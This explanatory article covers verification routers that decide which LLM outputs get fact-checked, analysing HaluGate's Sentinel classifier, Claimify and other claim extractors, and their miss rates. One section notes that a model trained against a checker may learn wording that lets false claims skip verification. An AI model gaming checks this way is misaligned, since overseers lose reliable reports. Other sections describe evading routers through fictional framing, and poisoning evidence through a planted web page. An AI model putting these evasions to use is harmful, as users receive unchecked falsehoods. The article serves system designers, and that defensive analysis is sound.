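# Evasion of fact-verification routing in language model agents

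## What a verification router does and how it can be evaded

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is sometimes false. One remedy is to have a second program, the verifier, check the text against evidence such as web pages, a company's own documents or database output. Checking every sentence takes time and money, and much of what people ask for, such as a poem or a bedtime story, contains little to check. Some systems therefore place a smaller component, the verification router, ahead of the verifier to decide which requests or statements go to fact-checking and which skip it.

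A router has to decide whether to send a text to the verifier largely from the text's wording, which is a poor guide to whether it asserts a fact. A false statement that reads like an opinion, a story or small talk may never reach the verifier. Sometimes a person words a statement this way on purpose, but it can also happen by accident.

### One answer, from request to reply

An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a search engine or a database, before it answers. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth*, by the developers of an open-source router for language models, traces one question through an agent. A user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. The model queries a landmark database, which returns the correct dates, 1887 to 1889, and a height of 330 metres. The model then drafts an answer that contradicts this result, giving a date of 1950 and a height of 500 metres.

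The router has classified the question as requiring a fact, so the system sends the draft and the database result to the verifier. The verifier checks for grounding, which means support for a statement in the supplied reference texts or tool results. It finds none for "1950" or "500 meters" and flags both. Depending on its configuration, the system can then block the reply, add a warning to its text, attach a warning that only other software reads, or log the problem and send the reply unchanged.

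Suppose instead that the user had asked for a birthday card to the Eiffel Tower that mentions the year the tower was completed. If the router classifies this as creative writing, the draft skips the verifier and the user receives a card with the wrong year, 1950. The database result still contains the correct date, but no component compares it with the draft.

In both versions, the router reads the user's prompt before an answer exists, and the check runs once there is a draft. This is request-level routing, and HaluGate, the system in the vLLM example, uses it. Statement-level routing works on the finished draft and decides whether to check each sentence or claim. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that labels each sentence of an answer by whether it requires a grounding check, which a sentence like "Here is what I found." does not. A developer can also make the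 decision by hand. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking*, the guide to a toolkit for controlling chatbots, describes one fact-check that runs only if the developer's script has switched it on before the reply, a setting meant to separate "an important question vs. chitchat".

A request-level router can avoid all the computation of a check, but it has to predict what the answer will contain. A statement-level router works from the actual sentences, so it cannot begin until the model has written something, and it has to make many more decisions.

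### Why systems do not check everything

Verification can take a long time. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports the time taken by VeriScore, a research tool that checks long answers against Google Search. VeriScore begins with claim extraction, which splits a text into statements that can be checked one at a time. An average answer has 14 sentences and yields 23 claims, so checking it takes 14 calls to an extraction model, 23 searches and 23 calls to a verification model, or about 60 calls and 100 seconds in total. The paper's own single-pass model is 6.6 times faster but still takes about 15 seconds. *InFi-Check* (2026) reports 34 to 38 seconds per check for its specialised models on long documents and long claims, and around 50 seconds for leading commercial models, though it notes that claims in practice are often shorter.

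Checking misleading text can also cost far more than generating it. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models write misleading news articles and ran a fact-checking agent on them. An article cost 1.45 US cents to generate and 17.86 cents to check, a ratio of about 12 to 1, and web searches made up roughly two-thirds of the cost of checking. For the cheapest of the seven models, the ratio reached 169 to 1. These articles were dense with claims, so an ordinary chat reply should cost less to check, but the imbalance is unlikely to disappear.

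The argument from cost is weaker where the evidence is already at hand. Google Cloud gives a delay of under half a second for its grounding check, and vLLM puts its own at 76 to 162 milliseconds, against 5 to 30 seconds for the model to write the answer. A router still saves computing power at this speed. If *p* is the share of requests that the router sends on, the average cost per request is

cost of routing + *p* × cost of checking

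and *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), a paper on the same software, puts the share of requests that skip the check at 40 to 60%. With *p* at one half, the checking bill falls by half.

Besides reducing cost, skipping verification for creative requests avoids pointless warnings. A verifier that looks for support in reference texts will find none for a line about whispering leaves, and the vLLM developers imagine the resulting warning: "your poem contains unsupported claims!" Users who often see such warnings will presumably learn to ignore them. The vLLM Semantic Router documentation page *Fact Check Signal* argues that treating all requests the same way constrains creative ones too much and can leave factual ones underprotected.

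### Claims, opinions and creative content

A verifiable claim is a statement that evidence could show to be true or false, whatever its wording. An opinion is a judgment that may rest on facts but that evidence cannot settle for everyone. Creative content, such as a poem or a story, is text that readers do not normally take as a report about the world. Most problems with routers begin with text that fits more than one of these categories.

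The sentence "I think the Eiffel Tower was finished in 1950" has the form of an opinion and may honestly report what the speaker believes, but it also gives the wrong date. *AFaCTA* (Ni, Shi and colleagues, 2024) discusses the same construction with a claim about a supposed COVID-19 cure, and criticises an earlier dataset for excluding all opinions from its factual claims. A false claim can do harm with or without "I believe" in front of it. Under *AFaCTA*'s definition, a statement is a factual claim if it explicitly presents some verifiable fact, even when the rest is subjective.

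Rajendhran and colleagues quote another definition, from VeriScore, that excludes subjective opinions, personal experiences, hypotheticals and advice. The 1950 date will get through if a designer applies that list to the form of the sentence, but not if they apply it to the content.

Many sentences combine verifiable and unverifiable content. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives its annotators the example of a sentence which says that California and New York introduced incentives for renewable energy, and that this highlights the importance of sustainability. It tells them to count the sentence as containing a factual claim because of the first half, although no evidence could settle the second.

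Specific statements are also easier to verify. Ni and colleagues regard "MIT is a good university" as less verifiable than a sentence that names a ranking, because the ranking gives a fact-checker somewhere to look. Their two expert annotators did not always agree. They scored 0.69 on political speeches and 0.58 on tweets about COVID-19, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In the speeches, most disagreements concerned statements whose verifiability was ambiguous. Some of any router's apparent mistakes will likewise be on statements that careful people would disagree about.

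Framing is wording or labelling that presents a claim as opinion, fiction, a question or someone else's report without changing the fact it conveys. Adding "I think" to a claim is a mild example.

### Two errors, and why one of them is silent

A router can make two kinds of error. It can miss a claim, by passing a verifiable claim or a request calling for one through to the user unchecked, or raise a false alarm, by sending something to verification that didn't need it. Suppose, in a hypothetical set of 10,000 requests, that half need a check, and that the router misses 8% of that half and flags 7% of the rest.

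| | Sent to verification | Passed through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a check | 4,600 | 400 (missed claims) | 5,000 |
| Needs no check | 350 (false alarms) | 4,650 | 5,000 |
| Total | 4,950 | 5,050 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of requests needing a check that the router passes through, here 400 of 5,000, or 8%. The false-omission rate is the share of passed-through requests that needed a check, here 400 of 5,050, or 7.9%. The two rates are close only because half of the requests needed a check. If nine in ten did, the same router would pass through 1,650 requests, including 720 that needed a check, and its false-omission rate would be 44%.

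Most of the 400 missed answers may well be correct, but the system has not checked them. The 8% miss rate is also an average over ordinary traffic. When someone words a claim to get past the router, the relevant figure is the miss rate on that wording, which could be far higher.

False alarms tend to be noticed because people complain about pointless warnings or delays. Misses are harder to notice because the reply looks like any other. For example, Google's Gemini chatbot had a feature that double-checked answers and highlighted some statements. According to the 2024 text of Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, a statement was left unhighlighted if there was too little information about it or if it was not meant to convey a fact. Readers could not tell which reason applied, or whether the system had mistaken a factual claim for a non-factual one.

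A checking service's summary score may also hide a false sentence that the service failed to check. In Google Cloud's examples, a two-sentence answer with one unsupported sentence scores 0.54, while another with one sentence exempt from checking scores 0.99. *Method*, Google Cloud's technical reference for the service, confirms that exempt sentences get no grounding check. A false sentence mistakenly exempted would therefore probably leave the score high.

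Silence also deprives developers of information they need to improve the router. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, describe this problem in a related setting, where a cheap verifier decides whether to consult an expensive, reliable one. If the system never consults the expensive verifier about answers the cheap one accepts, it can keep accepting wrong answers without getting the feedback needed to correct an overly lenient threshold. Their algorithm therefore sends a small random share of accepted answers to the expensive verifier. They also point out that an unflagged mistake can affect later steps, which matters for agents that build on their own earlier output.

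### Who or what can cause a miss

A user can try to evade a request-level router by trial and error, because the user writes the request, which may be all the router reads, and sees any visible warning on the reply. The user may want a false text without a warning to pass on to other people. Users have less control over a statement-level router because the model writes the sentences, but they can still ask for a particular tone or genre.

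Someone who writes a web page, e-mail or file that the agent reads is in a weaker position, and usually sees neither the request nor the reply. This person controls the wording of a passage that the model may carry over into its draft. For example, a travel page that recalls the tower's opening in 1950 as a fond family memory could lead the agent to repeat the date in the same form. This person cannot influence a router that reads only the user's message.

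The model has the most control over the draft because it writes every word, and its input normally includes the request and the tool results. It can evade the router without intending to deceive. If training rewards answers that a checker doesn't object to, wording that the router lets through earns the reward whether or not the claim is true, and the model may come to use such wording more often. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines a related failure, in which training against automatic tests of correctness teaches a model to make claims it cannot support, but it covers only small models on narrow tasks.

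Claims often evade verification without anyone intending it. The vLLM developers list "Debug this Python code" among the requests that need no fact-check. This is usually sensible, but a reply may mention which version introduced a function, and that is a verifiable claim. Such accidents probably account for most misses in everyday use, and a designer who thinks only about attackers will overlook them.

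### Evading the router and fooling the verifier

A false claim can also reach the user if the verifier checks it but gets the verdict wrong. Research on attacks has concentrated on this. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 attacks, of which 38 alter or invent claims and 13 tamper with the evidence. It describes fact-checking as a sequence that starts with claim detection, in which a system picks out what to check, followed by the search for evidence, the verdict and its justification. But it classifies attacks under only two targets, the search for evidence and the verdict.

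In one attack on claims, rewriting them in a conversational style cut the share of relevant documents that a Wikipedia search tool found from 90% to 72.2%. The verifier still received those claims but had fewer relevant documents to judge them with, so figures of this kind are weak evidence of how often a claim escapes checking altogether. If planted evidence, such as the travel page with the 1950 date, becomes the reference text, the verifier may compare the draft with it and report full support.

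ClaimBuster is a public service that picks out factual claims worth checking. Its developers warned as early as 2020, in *Gradient-Based Adversarial Training on Transformer Networks for Detecting Check-Worthy Factual Claims*, that it might be open to exploitation because replacing words with synonyms can strongly influence a classifier's output.

When a false claim fools the verifier, the system has at least checked it, and a reviewer can go back over the claim, the evidence and the verdict if they were logged. A claim that evades the router leaves at most a label marking it as not needing a check. Improving the verifier doesn't help with claims that never reach it. If the router misses a share *m* of false claims, and the verifier wrongly approves a share *f* of those it receives, the share that reaches the user without a warning is *m* + (1 − *m*) × *f*. With *m* at 8% and *f* at 10%, that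 is about 17%. A perfect verifier would reduce it to 8%, and any further reduction would have to come from improving the router.

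## Routing on the user's request

HaluGate is part of the vLLM Semantic Router, open-source software that sits between an application and one or more language models. For each request, the router works out a set of signals, such as the language, the topic and whether the request calls for facts. The developer who installs it writes rules that combine these signals, and each rule names a model and any extra processing, such as HaluGate. HaluGate stays off until a developer attaches it to a rule, according to the project's documentation page *Hallucination Detection*.

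vLLM published the design in December 2025. It consists of three small classifiers. One of them, called Sentinel, reads the user's request and acts as the verification router. The other two, the detector and the explainer, examine the answer.

### From question to warning

Sentinel gives the earlier question about the Eiffel Tower one of two labels, "needs a fact-check" or "needs no fact-check", with a confidence between 0 and 1. In vLLM's example, the confidence is 0.87. This is above the default minimum of 0.6, so the system records that the request needs a check. It also stores the database entry as evidence until the answer arrives.

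The detector then receives the evidence, the question and the model's wrong answer as one text, and labels each token (a word or part of a word) of the answer as supported or unsupported. By default, it flags a token only if its confidence is at least 0.8, and it joins neighbouring flagged tokens into spans. Here it flags two spans, "1950" and "500 meters". It does not flag "Paris" because the database entry gives the same location.

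The explainer compares each span with the evidence using natural language inference, which means judging whether one text follows from another. If the evidence supports the span, the system drops the flag as a false alarm. The severity is 4 if the evidence contradicts the span and 2 if it neither supports nor contradicts it. Both spans contradict the database entry, so the warning reports two contradictions and a severity of 4.

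The developers added the explainer because the detector is weak on its own. vLLM reports that the detector misses nearly half of the unsupported text and that a third of its flags are wrong. Its F1 score, which reflects both kinds of error, is 59%. The developers also tried a single model that would find unsupported text and classify the problem in one step, but it reached only 21.7%.

The explainer can remove wrong flags but can't add ones the detector missed, which limits what better routing could achieve. The detector's F1 of 59%, with a third of its flags wrong, implies that it misses about 47% of unsupported text. If that rate also held for whole claims, and Sentinel missed 8% of requests, about 51% of false claims would reach the user without a warning. If Sentinel missed none, the figure would still be 47%. The detector is therefore probably the larger source of undetected errors on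 ordinary traffic. Sentinel matters more when someone words requests to get past it, since its miss rate on those could be close to 100%.

### Three paths

A request can take one of three paths, depending on Sentinel's label and on whether there are tool results to compare the answer with.

| Sentinel's label | Tool results | What runs | Added delay | What the application receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
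| Needs no check | Present or absent | Sentinel only | About 12 ms | The answer alone |
| Needs a check | Absent | Sentinel only | About 12 ms | The answer, with a mark that it is factual but unverified |
| Needs a check | Present | All three classifiers | 76 to 162 ms | The answer, with a warning if the detector finds unsupported text |

The last column assumes the setting in which only other software reads the warnings.

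HaluGate checks an answer only against the evidence it has. If the model calls no tool and states that Einstein was born in 1900, the detector has nothing to compare the date with. vLLM acknowledges this limit and addresses it by marking such answers "unverified". An application can use the mark to show a disclaimer or send the answer to a human reviewer.

If Sentinel wrongly labels a request as needing no check, the request gets neither the check nor the mark. The application then cannot distinguish an unchecked birth date from a poem about autumn, which needs no check. Sentinel's label therefore matters even in a system with no tools, where the detector never runs.

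The lower end of the 76 to 162 ms delay is the sum of the median times for each stage: 12 ms for Sentinel, 1 ms for collecting the evidence, 45 ms for the detector and 18 ms for the explainer. The upper end is the sum of the 99th-percentile times. Both totals count the explainer once, although it has to process every flagged span. The tower answer has two flagged spans, so its median delay would be nearer 94 ms if the explainer processes them one after the other. Long evidence adds more delay, since the detector takes about 125 ms for 4,000 tokens of evidence and 365 ms for 16,000.

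### What the router saves

*vLLM Semantic Router*, the project's paper, gives the expected cost of handling one request as

E[cost] = *C*<sub>sent</sub> + *p*<sub>factual</sub> × (*C*<sub>det</sub> + *k̄* × *C*<sub>nli</sub>)

This is the earlier cost formula with the cost of a check split into its parts. *C*<sub>sent</sub> is the cost of running Sentinel, and *p*<sub>factual</sub> is the share of requests it sends on. *C*<sub>det</sub> is the cost of running the detector once on the answer, *k̄* is the average number of spans it flags, and *C*<sub>nli</sub> is the cost of running the explainer on one span.

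The median times can serve as a measure of computation. With one flagged span per answer, a full check takes 45 + 18 = 63 ms. If half of all requests need one, the average with Sentinel is 12 + 0.5 × 63 = 43.5 ms, which is 31% less than checking everything without a router. The paper's estimate of about 50% covers only the detector and the explainer. It omits Sentinel on the grounds that Sentinel runs at the same time as the router's other classifiers and so adds little waiting time, but Sentinel still uses computing power. On these figures, Sentinel reduces total computation only if it lets more than 19% of requests skip the check (12 ÷ 63). With 4,000 tokens of evidence, a check takes longer, and the saving when half of requests need one rises to about 42%.

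The formula also assumes that every factual request comes with evidence, and it includes no penalty for a missed claim. A Sentinel that labelled every request as needing no check would therefore have the lowest possible cost. Any developer who tunes the router on cost alone will push it toward skipping checks.

The paper's saving of about half follows from its 40 to 60% share of non-factual requests. vLLM puts that share at about 35%, so skipping checks on those requests would save about 35% if every check used the same resources. However, vLLM reports an efficiency gain of 72.2% without showing how it arrived at the figure.

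The two numbers would be consistent if the skipped requests took about 4.8 times as long to check as the rest. Detection time grows with the amount of evidence, but 16,000 tokens take only about 2.9 times as long as 4,000, so the skipped requests would have to contain far more text than the factual ones. This is conceivable for programming tasks but unlikely for poems and opinions.

The figures would also fit if about 57% of the factual requests skipped the detector because they had no tool results, since 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.57 is about 0.72. The detector would then examine only 28% of all answers, and about half of the saving would come from missing evidence rather than from Sentinel. Someone budgeting for such a system would do better to measure the share of their own requests that skip the check.

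### Sentinel's training and its accuracy

Sentinel is a version of ModernBERT, a small open model that developers use to classify text. The project's developers adjusted about 2% of its 149 million parameters. They trained it on 50,000 prompts, according to *HaluGate Sentinel*, the model card from llm-semantic-router (the project's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face).

Half of the prompts need a check. They come mostly from question-answering collections, such as SQuAD, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and from TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The other half need no check and include story ideas from WritingPrompts, creative and brainstorming tasks from Dolly, and coding, mathematics and opinion requests from Alpaca. The labels seem to be based on which collection each prompt came from, so Sentinel may have learned partly to recognise the style of each collection.

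The card describes the aim as approximating whether a prompt requires "world knowledge / external facts". It reports 96.4% accuracy on validation prompts, which the developers kept out of training.

*Fact Check Signal Routing*, the project's guide for version 0.1 of vLLM Semantic Router, gives lower figures for the same signal: 80 to 90% accuracy, 5 to 10% false positives (creative requests marked as factual), and 5 to 10% false negatives (factual requests marked as creative). It doesn't describe a test behind these figures, which are round and may be estimates.

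The miss rate implied by the guide's figures depends on whether its percentages are shares of each class or of all requests. If 5 to 10% of the requests in each class were mislabeled, accuracy would be 90 to 95%, which contradicts the guide. The figures are consistent if each percentage is a share of all requests, because the two errors then add up to 10 to 20%. In that case, if half of 10,000 requests need a check, Sentinel would miss 500 to 1,000 of the 5,000 that do, a miss rate of 10 to 20%. At the validation accuracy of 96.4%, with errors split evenly between the classes, it would miss only 180, or 3.6%.

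The guide's range is the more cautious basis for planning, because validation prompts usually come from the same collections as the training prompts, while real users write requests from outside those collections. The newest version of vLLM Semantic Router's documentation page on this signal contains no accuracy figures. Developers who want to know the miss rate on their own traffic will have to measure it.

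### Doubtful, long and non-English prompts

The model card includes sample code for connecting Sentinel to a router. The code sends a prompt to fact-checking if the label is "needs a fact-check" and the confidence is at least 0.6. All other prompts go straight to the language model, and nothing checks the answer.

The system skips the fact-check when Sentinel is uncertain. Suppose Sentinel gives a prompt a 55% chance of needing a check. It labels the prompt "needs a fact-check", but the code lets the prompt through unchecked because 0.55 is below the 0.6 threshold. The opposite label has no threshold, so a prompt with that label skips the check even at a confidence of 0.51.

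The code is a sample, with comments inviting developers to choose their own threshold, but the router's default configuration also uses 0.6. Prompts that the card describes as ambiguous, such as "Is time travel possible?", are the most likely to fall just below the threshold. For these, llm-semantic-router recommends a "default-to-safe" policy, which the sample code doesn't implement.

The same code cuts every prompt off after 512 tokens, or somewhat under 400 English words. If a user pastes in a long travel article and asks at the end when the tower opened, Sentinel receives only the beginning of the article, without the question. ModernBERT can process 8,192 tokens, so the limit comes from the code. According to the card, Sentinel is also unreliable on prompts in other languages, because the developers trained it only on English.

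Later versions of the software have partly addressed both limits. In version 0.2, the developers moved the fact-check classifier to a new base model, mmBERT-32K, which can read 32,000 tokens. Red Hat (2026) describes the base model as having 307 million parameters and covering more than 1,800 languages. The fact-check classifier may not work equally well in all of them, because its performance also depends on the prompts the developers used to train it.

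Version 0.2 also added an option to shorten long prompts before the classifiers read them. The software scores sentences by features such as their position and how distinctive their words are, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The language model still receives the full prompt. According to vLLM, the classifiers that look for personal data and for attempts to bypass safety rules also read the original text by default. The fact-check classifier reads the shortened version. In one of the project's speed tests, shortening reduced a prompt from 16,000 tokens to 512. If a developer turns this option on, the software might again remove a brief question from a long prompt before the fact-check classifier can read it, even though the new model could have handled the whole text.

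The larger model may also make routing slower than the fact check itself on systems without a graphics processor. On prompts of about 500 tokens, the developers measured roughly 10 ms for the topic classifier on a graphics processor, but 630 to 850 ms on an ordinary processor. The fact-check classifier uses the same base model. If it is similarly slow, routing on an ordinary processor would take more than half a second, compared with about 63 ms for the check in the December 2025 figures.

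### When the answer contains more facts than the request

All of these problems concern how Sentinel classifies the prompt, and better training or a different threshold could reduce them. Another weakness is that the system decides whether to check an answer before the model has written it, so nothing in the answer can change that decision.

The birthday card with the wrong year was one case, and a bedtime story can be another. Suppose the user asks for a story about a child who visits the Eiffel Tower, and a grandfather in the story says the tower was built in 1950. Sentinel labels the request as creative writing, which is correct by the standard of its training data. The detector therefore doesn't run, even if the agent has looked up the right date.

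A child may well remember the date. The grandfather is fictional, but most readers would assume the facts about a real monument are true, and the user had no reason to expect errors.

The project's examples include several requests of this kind. The version 0.1 guide describes a rule for medical information that exempts "Write a story about a doctor" from verification, although the story might mention how a treatment works. It classes "Explain investment strategies" as general advice that needs no check, although a useful explanation would probably say how different investments have performed. An answer to "What's your opinion on AI?", an example from vLLM, could cite figures on how many people use AI.

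More surprisingly, the model card says that the examples needing no check include summarisation tasks from Dolly. A summary consists almost entirely of claims about what another text contains, and the detector is designed to compare an answer with a supplied text. *vLLM Semantic Router* counts user-provided text as evidence, along with tool results. If Sentinel has learned to treat summaries as needing no check, the detector will not run on some of the answers it is best equipped to examine.

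The accuracy figures don't measure this problem, because the validation labels describe only the prompts. When Sentinel passes the bedtime story request through, the test counts the decision as correct, whatever the story claims. A Sentinel with 100% accuracy would make the same decision. Suppose 5,000 requests are correctly labeled "needs no check", but one answer in ten states a verifiable fact. The system would leave 500 answers with factual content unexamined, while its measured miss rate was zero. The one-in-ten rate is only an illustration, and the project has published no measurement of how often this happens. The true rate probably varies a great deal between, say, a poetry app and a homework helper.

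More training data could help when the request partly indicates what the answer will contain. A story about a real monument is more likely to include facts than a story about a dragon, and a classifier could learn the difference. But the same prompt can produce a story with three dates one time and none the next. A request-level router can at best estimate the chance that an answer will need checking, so it will either check some answers that contain no facts or skip some that do.

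This also gives users an easy way around the check. Someone who wants a confident paragraph about the tower without a warning can ask for it as part of a story. They don't need to know anything about Sentinel's training or threshold, because the router is designed to let story requests skip the check.

The newest documentation keeps this order. The notes for version 0.3, released in June 2026, still define the signal as whether a request needs factual verification (vLLM, 2026). The current page on the signal recommends it when creative prompts should bypass expensive checks. According to vLLM Semantic Router's *Hallucination*, the current page on the answer check, the check runs only after a rule has matched the request. The page's sample settings add a note to an answer with unsupported text and a warning to a factual answer without evidence. Version 0.3 also records which signals fired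 for each request, so a developer can look up afterwards why a request skipped the check.

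## Routing on each statement in the answer

A router that reads the finished answer can detect the grandfather's date in the bedtime story, whatever the user asked for. Such unrequested facts are common. *WildClaims* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,000 real ChatGPT conversations, excluding mathematics and coding. Only a third of the users' messages sought information, yet 18 to 51% of the conversations contained a claim worth checking, depending on the counting method. One user asked how English knights and samurai would have got on in the fourteenth century. The reply, which the study classes as creative writing, described a Bushido code as though it already existed then.

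A system that reads the answer still makes a routing decision when it picks out the sentences that contain claims, usually during claim extraction. If the extractor draws no claim from a sentence, the verifier never receives that sentence, and it stays in the answer unchecked.

### Claimify's two exits

Claimify, a claim extractor from Microsoft Research, splits an answer into sentences and uses a language model to process each one in three stages. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* sets out Claimify's rules in full.

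In the first stage, selection, the model reads the sentence together with the user's question and up to five sentences on either side. It can return the sentence unchanged, cut it down to its verifiable part, or mark it as having no verifiable content. For example, it removes "mind blowing" from a sentence about a neutron star spinning at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second. Claimify runs this stage three times and sends the sentence to the next stage if at least two runs find something verifiable. Otherwise it labels the sentence "No verifiable claims" and doesn't process it further.

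Sentences excluded this way in Microsoft's tests include advice to use public transport and a prediction that a treatment "could" transform transplant surgery. Another stated that many archaeological discoveries this century have changed our understanding of history. The model treated it as an introduction to the examples that followed, which is reasonable as long as the examples are checked.

The second stage, disambiguation, looks for words with an unclear reference, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows two readings. If a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning, the model rewrites the sentence to make that meaning explicit. If they wouldn't, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and drops all of it, even if part of it is clear.

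One sentence that Claimify dropped as ambiguous mentioned the announcement of a winning project "by Ryo Taniguchi on 28 February 2018". Taniguchi may have made the announcement or designed the project. On either reading, someone announced a winner on that date, which a fact-checker could look up, but Claimify discarded that claim with the rest of the sentence.

This caution is reasonable because if Taniguchi designed the project but the extractor passes on the claim that Taniguchi announced it, the verifier will reject a true sentence. Researchers who compare language models can drop a few sentences to avoid such mistakes. Dropping them is more harmful in a system that protects users, because users still read the unchecked sentences.

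The last stage, decomposition, splits what remains into claims that make sense on their own, adding context in brackets where needed. When it finds nothing to extract (0.8% of cases in the tests), Claimify applies the "No verifiable claims" label after all.

### Where other extractors draw the line

VeriScore, the research tool whose checks take about 100 seconds, selects and extracts claims with a single prompt (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024, *VERISCORE*). The prompt gives the model one sentence, along with up to three sentences before it and one after. The model extracts claims that describe a single event or state, and ignores advice, fiction and subjective opinion. If it finds no such claims, it returns "No verifiable claim".

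The number of claims varies widely with the type of text. VeriScore extracts about two claims per sentence from biographies but only 0.03 from stories. The stories average 34 sentences, so each yields about one claim. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the extractor can separate verifiable from unverifiable content. That is probably right for most stories, but we can't tell from the ratio alone how many real-world facts the extractor skipped. Song and colleagues also consider facts in creative writing a lesser concern, which is harder to accept for a story about a real monument.

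Factcheck-GPT sorts statements into four groups: factual claims, opinions, non-claims such as questions and commands, and other statements, such as "As a language model, I cannot...". It sends only factual claims to verification. In *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) tested how well ChatGPT recognises sentences with factual content. Of 311 sentences, 277 had factual content, and ChatGPT missed 46 of those (17%).

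The false-omission rate was much worse. ChatGPT's overall accuracy of 81.4% implies that it excused 68 sentences from verification, about two-thirds of which contained a fact. Sending every sentence to verification would have been more accurate, at 89.1%. Wang and colleagues chose answers that were dense with facts and likely to be wrong. Ordinary chat would give a milder result, but a router does the most damage on the kind of text they chose.

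An extractor can also drop a claim as irrelevant. SAFE, an earlier checking tool, has a final step that removes claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE on five texts, it removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. One gave the construction dates of a castle in Sicily, in response to a question about how beautiful castles once looked inside. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) repeats the criticism.

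Each of these boundaries can be avoided. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses an extraction prompt that treats hedged language differently from Claimify. When a sentence contains "may be" or "could be", the prompt requires the model to extract the underlying factual association if it can be traced to documentation, general agreement or reputable user reports.

### How much each method misses

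Microsoft researchers compared Claimify with five other methods on 396 answers from the company's Copilot chatbot. Three annotators marked which of the 6,490 sentences in those answers contained a factual claim. Every method used GPT-4o. The other methods included AFaCTA, which combines the results of several prompts, and DnD, which breaks sentences into claims but has no instructions for sentences that contain no claims.

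The table below shows the published results converted to error rates. The first three columns of figures are based on whole sentences, and the last on the separate pieces of verifiable information within them.

| Method | Miss rate | Non-factual sentences sent on | False-omission rate | Verifiable details missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 6.1% | 11.7% | 10.5% | 12.4% |
| VeriScore | 32.2% | 2.1% | 35.8% | 43.9% |
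| Factcheck-GPT | 3.9% | 43.5% | 10.4% | Not applicable |
| AFaCTA | 5.5% | 40.2% | 13.5% | Not applicable |
| SAFE | 0.5% | 93.5% | 11.8% | 12.6% |
| DnD | 0.4% | 97.3% | 20.3% | 7.8% |

In this comparison, which left out SAFE's relevance step, SAFE and DnD miss almost no factual sentences because they extract something from nearly every sentence, so they barely act as routers. VeriScore sends on very few nonfactual sentences but misses nearly a third of the factual ones. Claimify has the best overall accuracy, 91.8%, but about one in ten of the sentences it filters out contains a claim.

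The last column matters because an extractor can cover a sentence but omit the fact in it. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* gives the example of a sentence about the 50 stars and 13 stripes on the American flag. An extractor that returns only "numerous stars and stripes" has covered the sentence, but the verifier can no longer catch a wrong number. Claimify's miss rate doubles under this finer measure.

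The test favours Claimify because the annotators' guidelines share many of their examples with the prompt for Claimify's selection stage. The test therefore partly measures how well each method follows a definition that only Claimify received, and some of VeriScore's 32% must come from its narrower idea of a claim.

The coverage figures also exclude every sentence that Claimify labelled "Cannot be disambiguated". The researchers removed 590 sentences before calculating the figures. About 520 were fragments, headings, references and similar text, and the remaining roughly 70 were removed as ambiguous. If all of those 70 contained claims, Claimify's miss rate would be nearly 8% instead of 6.1%. The difference is small for ordinary Copilot answers, but it would be larger for text that someone had deliberately made ambiguous, and a miss rate calculated the same way as the published one would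 not include it.

VeriScore's reputation for strictness also depends on what it is compared with. Joko and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to apply its method and a simpler extraction prompt to the same 7,587 chatbot replies. VeriScore's method found 90,797 claims, while the simpler prompt found 31,108. A developer can't assume that a published miss rate will hold for a different model or kind of text.

Human judges may also fail to notice missing claims. Song and colleagues showed three raters texts, each with a list of claims from VeriScore and one from SAFE, and asked which list covered the verifiable content better with the least clutter. The raters preferred VeriScore's list 93% of the time. Their complaints about SAFE concerned surplus claims, such as "3.2 is a number". Raters can see surplus claims in the list but have to go back through the original text to find missing ones, which probably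 favoured VeriScore.

### How sharp is the line between fact and opinion?

The annotators in the Claimify study began with two practice rounds of nine answers each and discussed their disagreements after each round. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.44 in the first round to 0.54 in the second and 0.72 in the main study. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

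If about 63% of sentences are factual, as in the final sample, a score of 0.44 means that two annotators disagreed on roughly a quarter of the sentences, and a score of 0.72 means they disagreed on about 13%. The annotators all knew the field and had the same written guidelines, so the improvement probably reflects conventions they settled on while discussing difficult cases. Someone who wasn't part of those discussions would presumably label some sentences differently.

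Most sentences have a fairly clear answer, and the disagreement is concentrated in the rest. In the main study, both annotators felt confident about 82% of sentences, and their agreement on those was 0.86. If the confident and doubtful sentences had a similar mix of labels, the annotators must have disagreed on about four in ten of the other 18%, which is close to what guessing would produce.

One of the paper's authors settled many of the disagreements over these doubtful sentences, so the "correct" label often depended on that person's judgement. The gap between Factcheck-GPT's miss rate of 3.9% and Claimify's 6.1% is therefore too small to mean much. Doubtful sentences are also the easiest place to hide a false claim, because slight rewording can change the decision and a reviewer might well defend the result.

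Other studies found similar results. Joko and colleagues had two people judge whether claims were worth checking, a more subjective question, and measured agreement of 0.58 and 0.67 on claims from the two extraction methods. *VISTA* (2025) reports better results for identifying the claims in a dialogue, with an average overlap between annotators of 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. But its annotators edited a machine-generated list, which probably made their answers more alike.

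### Claim extraction in 2026

Newer models still miss claims. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026) compared the claims that five models extracted from company filings with those that human annotators had marked. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna recovered between 45 and 80% of the annotators' claims, depending on the category. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, recovered 58 to 92%, while the small GPT-oss 20B never exceeded 35%. Even the best model missed many claims in its weakest category. Some of the shortfall comes from models dividing the text differently from the annotators, and results on company filings may not carry over to chatbot answers.

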